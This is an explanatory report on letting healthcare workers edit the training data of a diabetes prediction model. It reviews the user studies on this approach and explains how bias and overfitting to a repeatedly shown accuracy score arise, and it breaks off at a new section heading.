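# Risks of giving domain experts control over training data: bias, overfitting and adversarial manipulation in user-steered models

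## What it means to let domain experts edit a model's training data

Some machine-learning systems let experts in fields such as medicine, who have little or no training in machine learning, change the data a model learns from and then retrain it. This is sometimes called data-centric steering. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) built such a system around a model that predicts diabetes and gave it to 74 healthcare workers, most of whom raised the model's measured accuracy. The researchers also describe the risks of their method.

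Their warning combines several claims that need different evidence. They write that direct control over training data "may inadvertently introduce biases", meaning that the edited data or the resulting model may misrepresent some patients. It may also cause overfitting, so that the model scores better in development than it will on new patients. They consider the danger greater "in the absence of rigorous validation by AI experts", meaning people trained to build and evaluate models. Steering by users could also open the system to "adversarial manipulation or unintended misuse".

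These claims are all hedged with "may" or "could". The study measured accuracy, effort, trust and understanding, but it did not measure bias, include patients from outside the dataset or involve an attacker. The warning is therefore an informed guess by people who have built one of these systems, and most of the evidence for or against it has to come from other work.

### The diabetes model and its data

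A prediction model is a mathematical rule that uses facts about a case to guess something unknown. The model in this example guesses whether a woman has type 2 diabetes. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of steering, describes the data, which cover 768 patients, all Pima Indian women over 21. The data can be pictured as a table in which each patient is a row, or record. Eight columns hold the variables the model uses to make its guess: plasma glucose, blood pressure, body mass index, insulin, skinfold thickness, age, number of pregnancies and a score for family history of diabetes. A ninth column holds the label, the answer the model should learn to give, which here is "diabetic" or "not diabetic".

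Training means that an algorithm goes through the labelled records and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its guesses match the labels as closely as it can manage. Nobody writes the medical rule in by hand. If high glucose goes with diabetes in the table, the model picks that up, and if the table contains a recording error or a coincidence, the model can pick that up too. So whoever edits the table edits the model. (The 2024 and 2025 studies used different algorithms, a random forest and then one by the name of LightGBM, but the steering works the same way with either.)

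A model's score on the records it learned from is a poor guide to its quality, because it may have memorised them. Developers therefore split the records into three sets. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) takes the standard definitions of these sets from a 1996 work by Ripley. Developers use the training set to fit the model and a second set to choose between versions of it, such as a simpler and a more complex one. The test set is "used only to assess the performance of a fully-specified classifier", so it plays no part in training or in choosing a version. With 768 patients, a developer might train on 500, use 134 to choose between versions, and leave the remaining 134 unused until the choice is final.

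Machine-learning researchers call the second set the validation set, but in medicine "validation" usually means confirming that a finished tool works, which machine-learning researchers call testing. Walston and colleagues point out that a well-known 2016 paper on detecting diabetic eye disease used "tuning set" and "validation set" for what engineers would call the validation set and the test set. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, avoids "validation" in the machine-learning sense and uses "tuning data" in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*. This report calls the second set the "development set" from here on. The ambiguity affects how people read the 2025 warning, because a nurse and an engineer who agree that a steered model needs "rigorous validation" may mean different things.

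The FDA glossary defines overfitting as a model learning its training data too thoroughly, so that it captures random fluctuations along with the real patterns. The model in *EXMOS* was correct on 84% of its training records and 80% of its test records. This four-point gap is mild, and the researchers chose the algorithm partly because it overfitted so little. But people can overfit too. Someone who tries twenty versions of the training data and keeps the one that scores best on the same few patients has chosen it partly because of luck. The steering system in *EXMOS* displayed test accuracy as the score for users to raise, so by Ripley's definition its test set served as a development set.

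### The steering cycle

The user starts at a dashboard that shows the model's accuracy, the number of records and variables used to train it, and the change since the previous version. The dashboard explains the model by showing which variables most affect its predictions and giving a few simple rules that approximate its behaviour. It also shows how each variable's values are distributed, how many are extreme, and a rating of overall data quality.

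Next, the user changes the data. In manual steering, she chooses which variables to include and uses sliders to set a lower and an upper limit for each one, which removes any record outside the limits. *EXMOS* gives the examples of a healthcare worker who leaves out diastolic blood pressure because he thinks it is unimportant for predicting diabetes, and another who excludes patients over 80 because she thinks they don't belong in the training data. In automated steering, the system lists faults in the data, such as outliers, strongly correlated variables or a shortage of diabetic patients. For each fault, it estimates how much it matters and shows the data before and after correction. The user can accept or decline these fixed corrections but cannot alter a record herself.

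Then the system retrains the model on the edited table and updates the display with a new accuracy figure and new explanations. The user reviews them and can edit the data again. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024), in *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*, also mention guardrails against abrupt changes to the data. Within those guardrails, the user decides what to try next.

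The updated display is nearly all the evidence she has about whether her edit was good, and it can mislead. The quality rating in *EXMOS*, for example, falls when the data contain outliers. A handful of 85-year-olds in a table of mostly younger women may well count as outliers. Deleting them would then improve the rating, even if the model will later have to make predictions for women of 85.

### Why researchers brought domain experts in

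The idea is older than the Leuven system. Traditionally, domain experts shape a model through machine-learning practitioners. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes a project to group proteins by structure. The practitioners produced a grouping and met the biochemists, who told them that two proteins should not be in the same group or that some group was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters and brought another attempt to the next meeting. This was so slow that they eventually wrote algorithms that let people explore many groupings in one sitting.

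Fails and Olsen (2003) named this quicker style in *Interactive Machine Learning*. Their program, Crayons, let people with no machine-learning background train an image classifier by painting over parts of a picture. The program showed its attempt to separate foreground from background, the user painted over its mistakes, and it tried again. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, trace similar efforts back to 2001 and think the approach is most valuable because it lets a domain expert train a model.

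The diabetes table, which contains an abnormal number of zeros, shows why domain experts are useful. A zero under "number of pregnancies" is ordinary, but a living patient cannot have a blood pressure of zero, so somebody probably entered it in place of a missing measurement. A nurse would see the difference at once, while an algorithm treats both zeros as ordinary numbers.

The nurse may not know how the model will respond to her correction, or how far to trust the new score. Domain experts know their own field but are new to machine learning, and each edit they make through a steering interface requires judgement in both. *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 14 people who were building models without formal training and 10 consultants, along with a survey of 98 other non-experts.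 Most had a deep understanding of their subject and of how their data might be flawed. Yet none of the 14 voiced any doubt about the validity of their own model, and many treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success, so some faulty models went into use. In the diabetes data, where healthy patients far outnumber diabetic ones, a model that labelled everyone healthy would have a respectable accuracy but miss every diabetic patient. Most of the non-experts in the study were software engineers, so its findings apply to nurses only by analogy, but there is little reason to expect nurses to be more suspicious of an accuracy figure than programmers are.

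Dudley and Kristensson point out that users bring their own errors and biases into training and, unless they notice this, blame the system for the poor result.

### Kinds of control, from weak to strong

"Control over training data" covers a range of powers, which the table below orders roughly by how much of the data the user decides.

| Kind of control | What the user does, in the diabetes example | What stays out of reach |
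|---|---|---|
| Rating outputs | Marks a prediction as good or bad | The records and variables themselves |
| Labelling records | States whether a given patient has diabetes | Which patients and measurements the table contains |
| Choosing variables | Drops blood pressure for every patient at once | The remaining columns and all labels |
| Removing records | Sets an age limit of 80, which deletes everyone older | The values and labels of the patients who stay |
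| Generating new records | Orders fifty artificial patients over 80, with glucose in a chosen range | The real records |
| Supplying a fine-tuning set | Brings a whole file of chosen examples for further training | What the model learned earlier, though even that can shift |

The order is not strict, since a few deliberately wrong labels could do more harm than deleting a useless column.

Ratings and labels, such as the "like" button on a film or music service, are the most common forms and the ones users find most restrictive. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people taught a robot by answering its stream of questions, and some reported that they began to "turn their brain off". In another experiment, researchers gave people paper mock-ups of an email classifier and let them correct it however they wished. The participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback, including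 proposals for new variables and changes to the weight of existing ones. Because of findings like these, designers moved toward the forms in the lower rows of the table.

Manual steering in the Leuven system lets the user delete rows and columns, but not relabel patients or add artificial ones. A later system from the same group, described in *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) by Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, gives users more control. Healthcare experts choose which underrepresented groups need more records, set the permitted ranges of values and the number of artificial patients, and then filter or edit what the algorithm generates. This review is needed because such algorithms can produce contradictory records, such as an obese patient with a body mass index below 18, which is underweight.

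Fine-tuning is mostly done on large general-purpose models. A developer trains the model once on enormous datasets, and others then adapt it with a smaller dataset of their own. The 2025 paper uses the term more loosely, for any retraining on improved data. This report uses the narrower meaning.

### One edit, four descriptions

Suppose that a nurse at a hospital uses the age slider in a model like this one to remove all patients over 80 from the training data. The edit might be right if the hospital will only use the model to screen younger people. It might also be any of four problems that discussions of steering often confuse with one another.

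It is an honest mistake if she meant to clear out impossible ages, such as 180, and stopped the slider in the wrong place.

It is a source of bias if the hospital will use the model on older patients after all. The FDA glossary defines bias as a systematic deviation in a model's predictions for certain groups compared with others, and a model that has never seen anyone over 80 has to treat a woman of 85 as if she resembled younger patients. *Explanatory Debiasing* offers a way to put a number on the gap in the data. The representation rate of a group is the number of its records divided by the number in the largest group:

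r = n(group) / n(largest group)

If the largest age group in the table were the 400 patients under 40, and 20 patients were over 80, the over-80s would have a rate of 20/400, or 0.05. The edit would reduce this already low rate to zero.

Keeping the limit at 80 is overfitting if she also tried 70, 75 and 85 and chose 80 because the score went up, and if the rise came from chance characteristics of a few patients in the evaluation set. New patients would not share those characteristics.

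A nurse's edit to the training data is manipulation if she wants the model to do badly on older patients, perhaps because somebody would rather the hospital did not find and treat them. Changing training data for this purpose is data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes design flaws that involve no adversary, so whether an edit counts as an attack depends on intent. The catalogue describes *training data control* as a capability in which an attacker "controls some or all of the training data". A steering interface gives a nurse essentially the same capability, whatever her intent.

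These descriptions can overlap, because "mistake" and "manipulation" describe what the nurse intended, while "bias" and "overfitting" describe what happened to the data and the score. A mistake can produce bias, and an edit meant as sabotage may also raise the accuracy. Testing the retrained model on patients over 80 could expose the bias, and scoring it on patients who played no part in choosing the limit could expose the overfitting. Neither test would reveal why she moved the slider, since the upper age limit is set to 80 whatever her reason.

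## What happened when healthcare workers edited the data

The Leuven group and its partners ran two main studies in which healthcare workers steered a model. Both used the diabetes data, and the participants' task was to raise the accuracy shown on the dashboard. *EXMOS* (2024) compared different ways of explaining the model, while the 2025 study compared manual with automated steering.

### Editing with three different dashboards

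For *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 volunteers through the Faculty of Health Science at the University of Maribor in Slovenia. The volunteers were registered nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees, all with experience caring for people with diabetes. The researchers excluded 22 who had skipped questions or not finished the task, leaving 70.

Each volunteer received one of three dashboards at random. The data-centric version described the training data, with features such as the quality rating. The model-centric version explained the model, with features such as the ranking of variables, and the hybrid version did both. After the exclusions, 25 people had the data-centric version, 27 the model-centric version and 18 the hybrid. Nobody worked without explanations, so the results can be used to compare the dashboards but not to determine whether explanations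 help at all.

After watching tutorial videos and exploring the system, participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy from 80%. They could edit the data by hand, accept automated corrections or do both, and they could retrain the model as often as they liked. The researchers asked them to go back to their best-scoring version before finishing, so the final score reflects each person's best attempt.

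With the hybrid dashboard, 16 of the 18 participants beat the starting accuracy. The figures for the other two dashboards are inconsistent. *EXMOS* reports that 59.25% of the data-centric group and 40% of the model-centric group improved, but 59.25% of 25 people is 14.8 people, and 40% of 27 is 10.8. Presumably either the group sizes or the percentages were swapped, since 16 out of 27 is 59.26% and 10 out of 25 is 40%. The data-centric group probably did do better. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023) reports that it slightly outperformed the model-centric group, and the final scores in *EXMOS* also suggest this. But the difference was not statistically significant, and I would not rely on the exact percentages.

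The headline result in *EXMOS* is that hybrid users reached significantly higher accuracy than either of the other groups. The evidence is good against the model-centric dashboard and weaker than it looks against the data-centric one. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test, which counts how often a member of one group outscores a member of the other. It yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the dashboards made no difference. Because they were making three comparisons, the researchers accepted only p-values below 0.0167. They report 0.001 for hybrid against model-centric and 0.004 for hybrid against data-centric. Yet the test statistic they print for the data-centric comparison, 142.5, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in groups of 25 and 18, which would miss their threshold. The printed figure may simply have a zero too many. (On another measure, the same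 two groups have a statistic of 145.5 and a p-value of 0.03.)

The hybrid group was also the smallest, and its members rated the task significantly more demanding on a standard workload questionnaire. If more people gave up on the hybrid dashboard than on the others, the 18 who finished may have been unusually persistent. Their trust in the system and understanding of it were about the same as in the other groups.

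The researchers also measured the effectiveness and efficiency of each kind of edit. *Effectiveness* is the share of attempts that raised accuracy above the starting value. *Efficiency* is the total time participants spent hovering the mouse over the controls, divided by the number of successful attempts, so lower is better.

| Dashboard | Manual: effectiveness | Automated: effectiveness | Manual: efficiency | Automated: efficiency |
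|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centric | 0.64 | 0.43 | 17.72 | 61.58 |
| Model-centric | 0.46 | 0.34 | 42.23 | 62.25 |
| Hybrid | 0.75 | 0.59 | 15.28 | 33.08 |

Manual edits succeeded more often than automated ones on every dashboard. But even on the dashboard where they did best, a quarter of manual edits failed to beat the starting accuracy, and on the model-centric dashboard more than half failed. The table can't show which kind of steering is better, because participants chose when to use each. Some might have tried the automated corrections only after running out of ideas.

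To find out why the dashboards worked differently, the researchers interviewed another 30 people from the same faculty, ten for each version. The interviews followed a demonstration and five minutes of exploring. Sixteen of the 30 thought model-centric explanations were not enough by themselves. One had seen the accuracy rise but said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". Others preferred their own knowledge to the model's ranking of variables. One participant said glucose mattered most, and that some specialist doctors might consider insulin important while nurses did not.

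The interviews contain some evidence that domain experts notice things an algorithm would miss. One participant looked at the many zeros in the table and suspected that "maybe it's not the patients, but instead, there's something wrong in the system". Another removed the extreme values and then said, "I trust the system better now as there are no extreme values", but that confidence is justified only if the values were errors.

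### Manual against automated steering

In the 2025 study, Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned 37 participants to manual steering and 37 to automated steering, instead of letting them choose. Everyone saw a dashboard that combined both kinds of explanation. Participants had ten minutes to edit the data and retrain the model as many times as they wanted, aiming for the highest accuracy.

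In the manual group, 84% of participants beat the default accuracy, against 67% in the automated group. That is about 31 people against 25, and a gap this size could be chance in such small groups. The final accuracy scores are stronger evidence because they were significantly higher in the manual group (p < 0.001). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen manual user would outscore a randomly chosen automated user about 77% of the time, counting ties as half.

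Manual edits also improved accuracy more often, in roughly 71% of attempts compared with 51% for automated edits. Manual users clicked much more, but they did not retrain the model significantly more often or spend significantly more time hovering over the controls, so their advantage doesn't seem to come just from making more attempts.

Both studies count any rise in accuracy, however small, as an improvement. On a test set of 134 patients, one more correct prediction would raise accuracy by about 0.75 percentage points, enough for the participant to count as successful. The researchers plot the final scores but don't state an average gain. Participants also used the scores to choose their edits, so the scores don't establish that the models would do better on new patients.

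It is also unclear how much of the gain came from medical knowledge. Neither study tested people who knew nothing about diabetes, or a program that moved the sliders at random. A layperson who tried a few age limits and kept the best one might also have raised the accuracy. The manual and automated groups had similar backgrounds, so comparing them provides evidence about the controls but little about how much the expertise contributed.

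The researchers conclude that manual steering did not harm trust. They measured trust with a questionnaire before and after the task, and it did not change significantly in either group. This is reassuring for anyone worried that extra control puts people off. Ideally, though, users would trust a good model more than a bad one, and the researchers found no significant correlation in either group between a participant's final accuracy and their trust. With 37 people in each group, they could have missed a modest relationship.

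To measure understanding, the researchers tested whether participants could identify what drove the system's predictions and work out how it would respond to changed conditions. Scores rose significantly in the manual group (p = 0.019) but not in the automated group (p = 0.093). One participant said that playing with the settings had helped. However, the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly (p = 0.68), so the experiment doesn't show that editing the data by hand teaches people more about the model.

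### Failed edits, and fears about them

About 6 of the 37 manual users and 12 of the 37 automated users never beat the default accuracy. Across all attempts, 29% of manual edits and 49% of automated ones did not improve accuracy. Some of these will have left it unchanged, but others lowered it. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that some manual users became sceptical when their attempts to improve the model made it worse.

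Several participants had worried about this. One manual user said, "There is too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly". *EXMOS* reports that six of the ten people interviewed about the model-centric dashboard feared a wrong edit could lead to poor predictions. The fear was sensible, because their dashboard showed them almost nothing about the data they were editing, and most manual edits made with it in the larger study had failed. Some wanted to make changes as a group or have colleagues approve them, and a few asked for a way to return to earlier versions.

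Six of the 30 interviewees also wanted the system to draw more attention to changes in the number of patients. A slider can quickly delete a large part of a small table. *EXMOS* therefore recommends a warning when an edit substantially reduces the training data.

A fall in accuracy is in one respect the least worrying failure, because the user sees it and can try something else. An edit that raises the overall score but worsens predictions for a small group of patients would look like a success to the user, and both studies would have counted it as one. The 2025 researchers ask whether healthcare experts should prioritise accuracy or data quality when the two conflict, but they leave the question open. Their participants did not face this choice because they were told to maximise accuracy.

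### Who took part

Most participants were young. In *EXMOS*, 63 of the 70 people in the main study and 28 of the 30 interviewees were between 18 and 29, and in the 2025 study 60 of the 74 were in their twenties. Most had at least three years' experience in healthcare (54 of the 70 and 42 of the 74), but few had the decades of practice that "domain expert" may suggest. These studies don't show whether senior clinicians would spot more errors in the data or be more willing to overrule it when it was right.

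Recruitment limits the findings in other ways. *EXMOS* acknowledges that recruiting all participants from one institution may have introduced bias. In the 2025 study, participants self-reported their familiarity with the medical variables.

The experiments also differed from hospital work because participants edited records of Pima Indian women they had never treated, collected by people they didn't know. Seven of the 30 interviewees said that knowing how the data was produced would increase their trust. A nurse working with her own ward's records might know that a zero means a broken monitor, or that a particular clinic sees only the sickest patients. The experiments may therefore understate what domain experts can contribute. They may also understate the dangers, because nobody had a reason to cheat, no patient depended on the result, and ten or fifteen minutes left little time for repeated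 edits.

### People training models in other fields

Interview studies of people who build models for their own purposes fill part of this gap, although they don't measure how good the models were. The non-experts Yang and colleagues studied in 2018 usually started with a dataset they already had and looked for a use for it. When a model performed badly, most knew only to add more data, and none had ever removed or simplified a variable to fix a problem.

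This is nearly the opposite of manual steering, which can only remove data. Adding data indiscriminately can introduce errors, while deleting data can remove patients the model needs to learn from. The tool seems to strongly influence which of these mistakes people can make.

The professional consultants in the same study started with a simple model and changed one component at a time, so that if something broke they would know why. They checked the data before training and monitored a model for weeks after putting it into use. The non-experts did none of this routinely, and none of them mentioned overfitting. Sometimes this didn't matter. One developer trained a system to recognise household sounds, such as the ding of a microwave, and it worked only in his own home, which was the only place he needed it. Overfitting is a more serious problem for a nurse whose model will be used on new patients.

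Lawyers are a closer comparison because their expertise is in the material, not in programming. In *Dancing with the AI Devil*, Mikhail, Roegiest and colleagues (2020) interviewed nine users of Kira, a program that finds clauses in contracts. Five had a legal background and the others were experts in other fields. The study comes from Kira Systems, which sells the program, and the participants were its customers, so the sample excludes people who had tried the software and given up.

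Kira's users train a model by highlighting examples of the clause they want it to find. The program then estimates how well the model works by cross-validation, which splits the documents into parts and repeatedly trains on all but one part and tests on the one left out. It reports *precision*, the share of passages the model found that were correct, and *recall*, the share of all correct passages that the model found. Participants struggled with exactly what these scores meant, but all found them reassuring, and some compared them to a student's grade.

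They were still more cautious than the people Yang's team interviewed. They understood that a score depended on the documents they had used for training and might not hold for unfamiliar kinds of contract, and they made spot checks to avoid relying on the program too much. Practice may explain some of the difference, since they had about two years' experience with the program on average, while the healthcare workers had minutes of experience.

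The program's design probably helped too. Kira lists every passage the model wrongly picked out or missed, and users can open each one in its original context. Mikhail and colleagues found that participants relied heavily on these lists to decide what to change. One user kept notes on which scanned documents the model could and couldn't handle, then added more of the difficult ones to the training data. The diabetes dashboard had no list of the patients the model got wrong, and eleven of the 30 *EXMOS* interviewees asked for explanations of individual cases.

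## Overfitting to an accuracy score that is shown again and again

Most participants in the Leuven studies raised the accuracy score on their dashboards, but they also used that score to choose their edits, so it is a less reliable measure of how well their models would work on new patients.

### How a test set stops being a test

A test score is an estimate from a sample. Suppose a model would be correct for 80% of all the patients it might be used on, and a developer scores it on 154 of them. The standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 154), is 3.2 percentage points, so she could easily see 77% or 83%. If she chose the model before scoring it, this does little harm, because the estimate is right on average.

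Now suppose she scores ten versions and keeps the best. Each score is the version's real quality plus some luck with those 154 patients, and the version at the top probably had more luck than most. The quality carries over to new patients but the luck doesn't. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, writes the problem as an inequality:

E[max Δ̂(c)] ≥ max E[Δ̂(c)]

Here Δ̂(c) is candidate c's measured gain over the current model on the available data, and E is the average over all the patient samples the developer might have drawn. The left side is the average gain she sees if she always picks the top-scoring candidate. The right side is the gain she would get from the candidate that is really best. The gap between them can grow with the number of candidates.

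A user can overfit like this without seeing any test patient's data. If the accuracy rises to 81% after one edit and falls to 79% after another, she has learned something about the people in the test set, and her next edit will depend on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call this kind of work adaptive. A statistician can correct for twenty comparisons planned in advance, but adaptive edits are harder to correct for because the user would have tried different ones if the first score had been different.

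Participants in *EXMOS* could see the test accuracy and adjust their work in response, and they were told to keep their best-scoring version. The researchers had also looked at test accuracy, presumably on the same patients, when they compared six algorithms and three tools that build models automatically. They chose a random forest, which had the highest score of the nine, one point ahead of logistic regression.

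It is easy to forget that repeatedly choosing a model by its accuracy score tends to inflate that score. In a comprehension quiz, Bhattacharya and colleagues showed participants a dashboard with a displayed accuracy of 82% and asked which of several statements about it was correct. The intended answer was presumably that the model could be expected to classify 820 of 1,000 patients correctly. That would be a fair forecast if nobody had chosen the model by its score.

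### The best of several useless edits

*EXMOS* doesn't state the size of its test set, so the following illustrative calculation assumes the common choice of one fifth of the 768 patients, which is 154. It also assumes that each edit changes the model's answer for 10% of them, about 15 people, and that the edit is useless because each change is as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

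The net result is like tossing a coin 15 times and subtracting tails from heads. Its standard deviation is the square root of 15, or about 3.9 patients out of 154, which is 2.5 percentage points. So a single useless edit typically moves the accuracy up or down by about 2.5 points.

Someone who makes several independent edits and keeps the one with the best score can expect to see a gain. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it.

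| Useless edits tried | Average apparent gain of the best one | Chance that at least one beats the default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 3 | 2.2 points | 87.5% |
| 5 | 3.0 points | 97% |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 99.9% |

The last column ignores ties, which would lower the chances a little.

Real edits are not independent. Age limits of 75 and 80 remove many of the same patients, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between scores were 0.5, the best of ten would gain about 2.8 points instead of 3.9. Small edits also have less effect. Changing 2% of the answers would typically shift the score by 1.1 points. But a user who keeps each lucky edit and builds on it may raise the score more than one who picks from separate attempts.

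The paper doesn't specify whether the sliders also removed patients from the test set. If they did, the problem is worse than overfitting, because a user could raise the score without improving a single prediction. Suppose the model is right about 123 of the 154 patients (80%), but only 12 of the 20 oldest. Excluding those 20 leaves 111 right out of 134, or 83%. The researchers have published their code, which should show whether the sliders changed the test set and how large that set was.

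### Could chance explain the 2025 results?

In the 2025 study, 84% of the people using manual steering beat the default accuracy. If every edit had an even chance of beating it, half of them would have succeeded on the first try, three quarters within two and 87.5% within three. Bhattacharya and colleagues plot how often people retrained the model but don't state an average. Three attempts would easily fit into ten minutes, so the 84% is weak evidence that anybody improved the model.

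The success rate per attempt looks more convincing, since manual edits raised the accuracy about 71% of the time. If 37 people made three attempts each, that would be 111 attempts, and a fair coin tossed 111 times would almost never come up heads 71% of the time.

But successive edits depend on one another. If the researchers measured success against the starting accuracy, as they had in *EXMOS*, then later attempts also count as successes for as long as the user leaves a lucky edit in place. Suppose each user makes three attempts, with a 50% chance of success on each until one succeeds, and then makes only minor changes that preserve the gain. The success rates on the first, second and third attempts are then 50%, 75% and 87.5%, which average 71%. Chance alone would come close to both of the study's figures. The scenario is contrived, and it uses three attempts because that number fits the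 figures, but it shows that a high success rate doesn't rule out luck.

There are also reasons to think some of the gains were real. If the researchers picked the default model partly for its test score, as in the earlier study, luck had probably raised that score. A useless edit would then tend to score lower, so its chance of beating the default would be below one half. The table also contains obvious errors, such as blood pressures of zero, and a nurse might improve the model by removing them.

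The advantage of manual over automated steering is also ambiguous. The manual group's final scores were clearly higher, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference between the groups. But manual users had far more options, so some of their extra accuracy may come from a wider search for settings that happened to score well. Keeping or dropping each of eight variables gives 255 combinations, even without adjusting any sliders, whereas accepting or declining each of, say, five corrections gives 32.

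Automated corrections can also lower a model's accuracy while making it more useful. Adding artificial diabetic patients to the training data usually makes a model catch more diabetics but also raise more false alarms. Where most patients are healthy, those false alarms can lower accuracy, even if a clinic would prefer the new model.

Scoring the participants' final models on patients from outside the dataset would show how much of the gain was real.

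### An experiment with a second score

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, let people edit a model against one score and kept a second score from them. The model's task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers measured its performance by F1, which combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

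F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 has an F1 of 0.45, although their ordinary average is 0.6.

The participants were 25 researchers and students who had taken a machine-learning course, built models themselves, or both. Each worked on a random forest trained on 400 reviews, with another 100 reviews as the development set. For each of 56 words in turn, the system trained one model with the word and one without, then displayed both models' F1 on the development set and ten examples of the word in use. If the participant judged the word irrelevant, the system dropped it and retrained the model before moving on. At the end, each participant's first and last models were scored on 2,500 reviews that had not been used in the editing.

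On average, F1 on the development set rose from 0.767 to 0.807, while F1 on the test set fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The four-point gain gave participants good reason to think their model had improved, but it did no better on new reviews.

Wu and colleagues report that the fall on the test set was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), so the cautious conclusion is that the editing failed to help. But this p-value doesn't seem to match their other figures. An average fall of 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019 among 25 people is nearly three standard errors from zero, which would normally be significant. Either the evidence of harm is stronger than they claim or one of the numbers is wrong.

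Knowing machine learning did not protect these participants from overfitting, even though they relied little on the score. They rated its importance to them at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their own sense of how positive or negative a word was. Their decisions were consistent with these ratings. On average, removing the word improved the development score in 25.8 of the 56 cases. Participants dropped about 14 of those words (55%) and about 14 of the other 30 (47%). Even this slight preference for removals that improved the score was accompanied by a four-point rise in it. The healthcare workers in Leuven's experiments were told to maximise accuracy and probably relied on the score more.

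The researchers also ran 97,200 simulated editing sessions to see whether the result depended on one set-up. They varied the algorithm, the amount of data and the editing method, and used tweets and emails (sorted into spam and genuine) as well as film reviews. Some simulated users decided which changes to accept by the development score, some by the emotional strength of the words, and some by a mixture that imitated the real participants. Each session ended after the simulated user rejected 1,000 changes in a row. Overall, none of these three ways of deciding had a reliable effect on test F1.

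Editing did help under some conditions. Test F1 rose slightly on average when there were 500 records to divide between training and development, but there was no clear effect with 1,000, and F1 fell with 5,000. It rose slightly for film reviews and fell for tweets and emails. It also rose under extreme regularisation, which forces a model to stay simple, but those models performed poorly even after editing.

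The diabetes table has 768 patients, which is closer to the size at which editing helped. It also has only eight variables, compared with about 6,460 words and phrases in the film model, so there are fewer columns to drop by mistake. More importantly, the experiment tested only the removal of variables, while a nurse can also remove faulty records. Wu and colleagues suggest that people's effort would be better spent on checking the quality of the training data and analysing the model's errors. Their study is strong evidence that a development score can rise without the model improving, but weaker evidence about what a nurse achieves by deleting impossible blood pressures.

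### How often accepted gains disappear

Sunaryono measured how much harm this does across many datasets. In each trial, a program used 1,800 labelled records to compare the current model with up to 173 alternatives, which changed the cut-off for a positive prediction or blended several models. The program accepted the best alternative if it showed any gain. Sunaryono then scored the accepted update on records set aside from the start, and counted it as a *false improvement* if it did no better on them than the model it replaced.

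Across five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were false improvements. In the 12 clinical tasks the figure was 20%. Of the updates that appeared to gain half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false, compared with 0% to 4% of those that appeared to gain more than two points.

So most of the accepted updates were real improvements, even under a naive rule. This is somewhat reassuring for people who choose by a reused score, but those trials used far more data than the Leuven group did. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so scores on 154 patients vary about 3.4 times as much as scores on 1,800. A half-point gain in Sunaryono's trials therefore corresponds roughly to a 1.7-point gain on the diabetes model, and a two-point gain to almost seven. A nurse who raised the accuracy from 80% to 81.5% would be in the range where about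 half of the gains disappear. This conversion assumes that her edits are about as good as the program's candidates, which nobody has tested.

### Sealed test sets

The basic remedy is to keep the development and test sets separate, as Wu and colleagues did. Users can check the development score as often as they like, but nobody sees the test score until they have settled on a final model. If the result disappoints them and they return to editing, that test set has become a second development set, and the next version needs a new test set.

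This costs data, and small datasets have little to spare. Take again an edit that changes 10% of the model's answers, but suppose that it brings a real gain of three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870 patients

which is more than the whole diabetes dataset. A sealed set of 154 would still give an honest estimate, and it might expose a disaster, but it couldn't confirm an improvement of the size that users are likely to make.

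Cross-validation, the method built into Kira, makes better use of scarce data. If all 768 patients contributed to the score, the best of ten useless edits would raise it by about 1.8 points instead of 3.9. Cross-validation doesn't eliminate overfitting, because the user still chooses edits based on the same patients each time. Dwork and colleagues point out that it would not have prevented the overfitting in their experiment.

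Relaxing the strict rule of opening the test set only once adds a risk whose upper limit can be calculated. For a model chosen in advance, the chance that its score on n patients misses its true accuracy by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2τ²n). With 2,500 patients and a margin of five points, that limit is about 7 in a million. If the user then asks ten yes-or-no questions in turn, such as "Is the accuracy at least 80%?", there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. A user who follows a fixed procedure can therefore arrive at no more than 1,024 different models. Multiplying the original limit by 1,024 still keeps the chance of a miss below 1%. With 154 patients, however, the limit is 93% before the user has asked anything, so the formula guarantees practically nothing.

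Short answers are safer because they reveal less about the test patients. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) bases a method on this idea, in which the analyst learns only whether a hypothesis passes.

### The reusable holdout

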